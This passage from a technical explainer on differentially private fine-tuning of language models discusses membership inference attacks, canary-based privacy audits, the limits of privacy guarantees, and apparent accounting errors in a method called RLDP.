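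Private training can protect typical examples much better than its guarantee implies, since the guarantee must hold for the worst possible dataset and example. Leemann and colleagues note that models with ε above 5,000 are still somewhat resistant to membership inference. They propose a weaker guarantee that requires less noise and covers only examples drawn from the data distribution. This weaker guarantee is reasonable when nobody can plant examples in the training data, but a person with a very rare disease may want the stronger one.

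A defence without a mathematical guarantee can also defeat an attack. Chen and colleagues tested SOFT, which finds influential training texts and paraphrases them before fine-tuning. SOFT cut WBC's AUC from 0.837 to 0.494 and left perplexity almost unchanged. But WBC tests for the original wording, and the paraphrases used in training may contain the same private facts. An attack that tested for meaning might still work.

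### Measuring leakage with canaries

An auditor can turn a successful attack into evidence about ε by rearranging the limit:

ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The attack gives a lower bound on ε. If this bound is higher than the ε the developer claims, the claim must be wrong. Otherwise, the claim could be right, or the attack could be too weak to disprove it.

At the claimed ε of 8, WBC's result gives a lower bound on ε of log(7.8%/1%), or about 2.1, before allowing for sampling error. The Gaussian formula gives a tighter lower bound from the same result. A TPR of 7.8% at 1% FPR requires μ to be at least 0.91, which corresponds to an ε of about 3.9. WBC's detection rates at 10% and 0.1% FPR give similar values of μ, 0.92 and 0.86. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' observation that estimates of μ are fairly stable across thresholds.

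Attacks on ordinary texts rarely test the worst case, so auditors insert canaries, examples designed to be easy to detect if the model trained on them. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) explains that stronger canaries and attacks produce higher lower bounds on privacy loss.

Early audits trained many models with a canary and many without it, then counted how often an attack could tell them apart. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces this approach for DP-SGD to data-poisoning audits by Jagielski and colleagues. Leemann and colleagues describe later audits, published by Nasr and colleagues in 2021 and 2023, in which the attacker's success matched the theoretical limit. This means the analysis of DP-SGD is essentially tight, so a better proof could not justify much less noise against the same attacker. But these tests were extreme, and one used a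 dataset containing only the canary. The attacks were much weaker when the auditors placed realistic restrictions on the attacker.

Counting runs is an inefficient way to prove a large ε. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack classifies all of them correctly. The true FPR could still be about 0.3%, so the lower bound on ε is only log(0.997/0.003), or 5.8. Most auditors lack the resources to train 2,000 language models.

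**One training run.** Steinke and colleagues (2023) avoided this by inserting many independent canaries into a single run. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once and guesses the results of the tosses. Ignoring δ, differential privacy limits the chance that any guess is right to

e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

even if the auditor already knows the results for all the other canaries. The number of correct guesses therefore cannot systematically exceed what a biased coin with this probability would produce. The auditor may skip uncertain cases and guess only for the canaries with the most extreme scores.

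If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6. If all 100 are right, the lower bound is 3.5. Proving that ε is at least 8 this way would take almost 9,000 correct guesses in a row. RLDP's canary test used ten secret strings, and even perfect guesses about a similar number of canaries would prove only that ε is at least 1.1.

Later work has made one-run audits more informative. *Let's Ask Gauss* describes a refinement that tests the whole curve of TPR against FPR instead of a single (ε, δ) pair, much like the Gaussian calculation for WBC. Other work selects the most reliable guesses more carefully or strengthens the attack with quantile regression. Researchers have also studied the limits of what this kind of guessing audit can prove.

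A good canary for a language model has to be unusual but still learnable. Panda and colleagues (2025) built theirs from pairs of tokens. According to Mitchell and colleagues, each token in a pair occurs exactly once in the fine-tuning data, and the two never occur together. Repeating the pair 30 times gives a 60-token canary.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that such text is too unlike what real users write, and that LoRA may have trouble learning it. They instead had a language model write examples in the style of the private data, at a high temperature to make its word choices less predictable. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on Enron emails, using 3,000 canaries and holding back another 3,000. Their attack was also base-calibrated, scoring each canary by how much its log probability increased over the base model. On LoRA models, these canaries gave stronger signals than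 earlier designs.

The main experiments used models trained without differential privacy, so they show how well the canaries work but not how tight the audit would be on a private model. The reported μ is the highest across many thresholds, which tends to overstate leakage slightly when the true value is small. The most detectable canaries were less predictable at higher LoRA ranks, so an auditor may need different canaries for different models.

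Mitchell and colleagues also audited synthetic text, which developers sometimes release instead of the model. They fine-tuned a second model on the synthetic text and tested whether it gave higher probabilities to the original canaries. The attack could find faint traces of the canaries across many generated texts, even when none of the texts copied one. If the original model is differentially private, the same limit on detection applies to the text it generates.

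### What the guarantee leaves out

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. If someone's letter was in the pretraining data, the base model may already have memorised it, and adding noise during fine-tuning won't remove what it memorised. The guarantee for the fine-tuning data still holds, because the base model is the same whether or not the letter is in the fine-tuning set.

The usual definition of differential privacy protects one example, which may be only one of a patient's many notes. Adding or removing k examples multiplies μ by up to k. With ε = 1, or μ = 0.27, the Gaussian limit allows an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate to detect a single note at most 0.24% of the time. For a patient with ten notes, μ could be 2.7, and the limit on detecting the patient would rise to about 34%. A developer can protect whole patients by clipping each patient's combined gradient,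 but this usually requires more noise. Even then, a patient's details may appear in someone else's record.

Auditors can test this weakness by inserting the same artificial canary several times. This avoids repeating a real patient's notes, which would expose that patient further.

The privacy accountant usually computes ε for one training run. If a developer trains 20 private models with different settings and uses the private data to pick the best, the choice can also reveal something about that data, so a correct ε has to account for all 20 runs.

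Errors in the code or the accounting can make the reported ε wrong. The calculation assumes that the program clips every gradient, samples batches at random and adds the right amount of noise. If the developer shuffles the data and works through it in order, but computes ε as if each batch were an independent random sample, the reported ε may be too low. Rounding can also matter, because computers store noise with limited precision. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) cites a paper on this problem and a case study that used auditing to debug differential privacy.

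The published description of RLDP appears to contain two privacy-accounting errors. First, the method clips each pair of LoRA matrices separately and scales the noise for each pair to that pair's own limit. One example can affect every pair at once, so with 24 pairs its total effect relative to the noise can be √24 (almost five) times what it would be with one pair. The formula for ε does not include the number of pairs. Second, the controller sets the clipping limits from exact statistics of the private gradients, and the accounting ignores what those choices reveal. If the code follows the description, RLDP's true ε is higher than reported, and ten canaries would be far too few to detect the difference.
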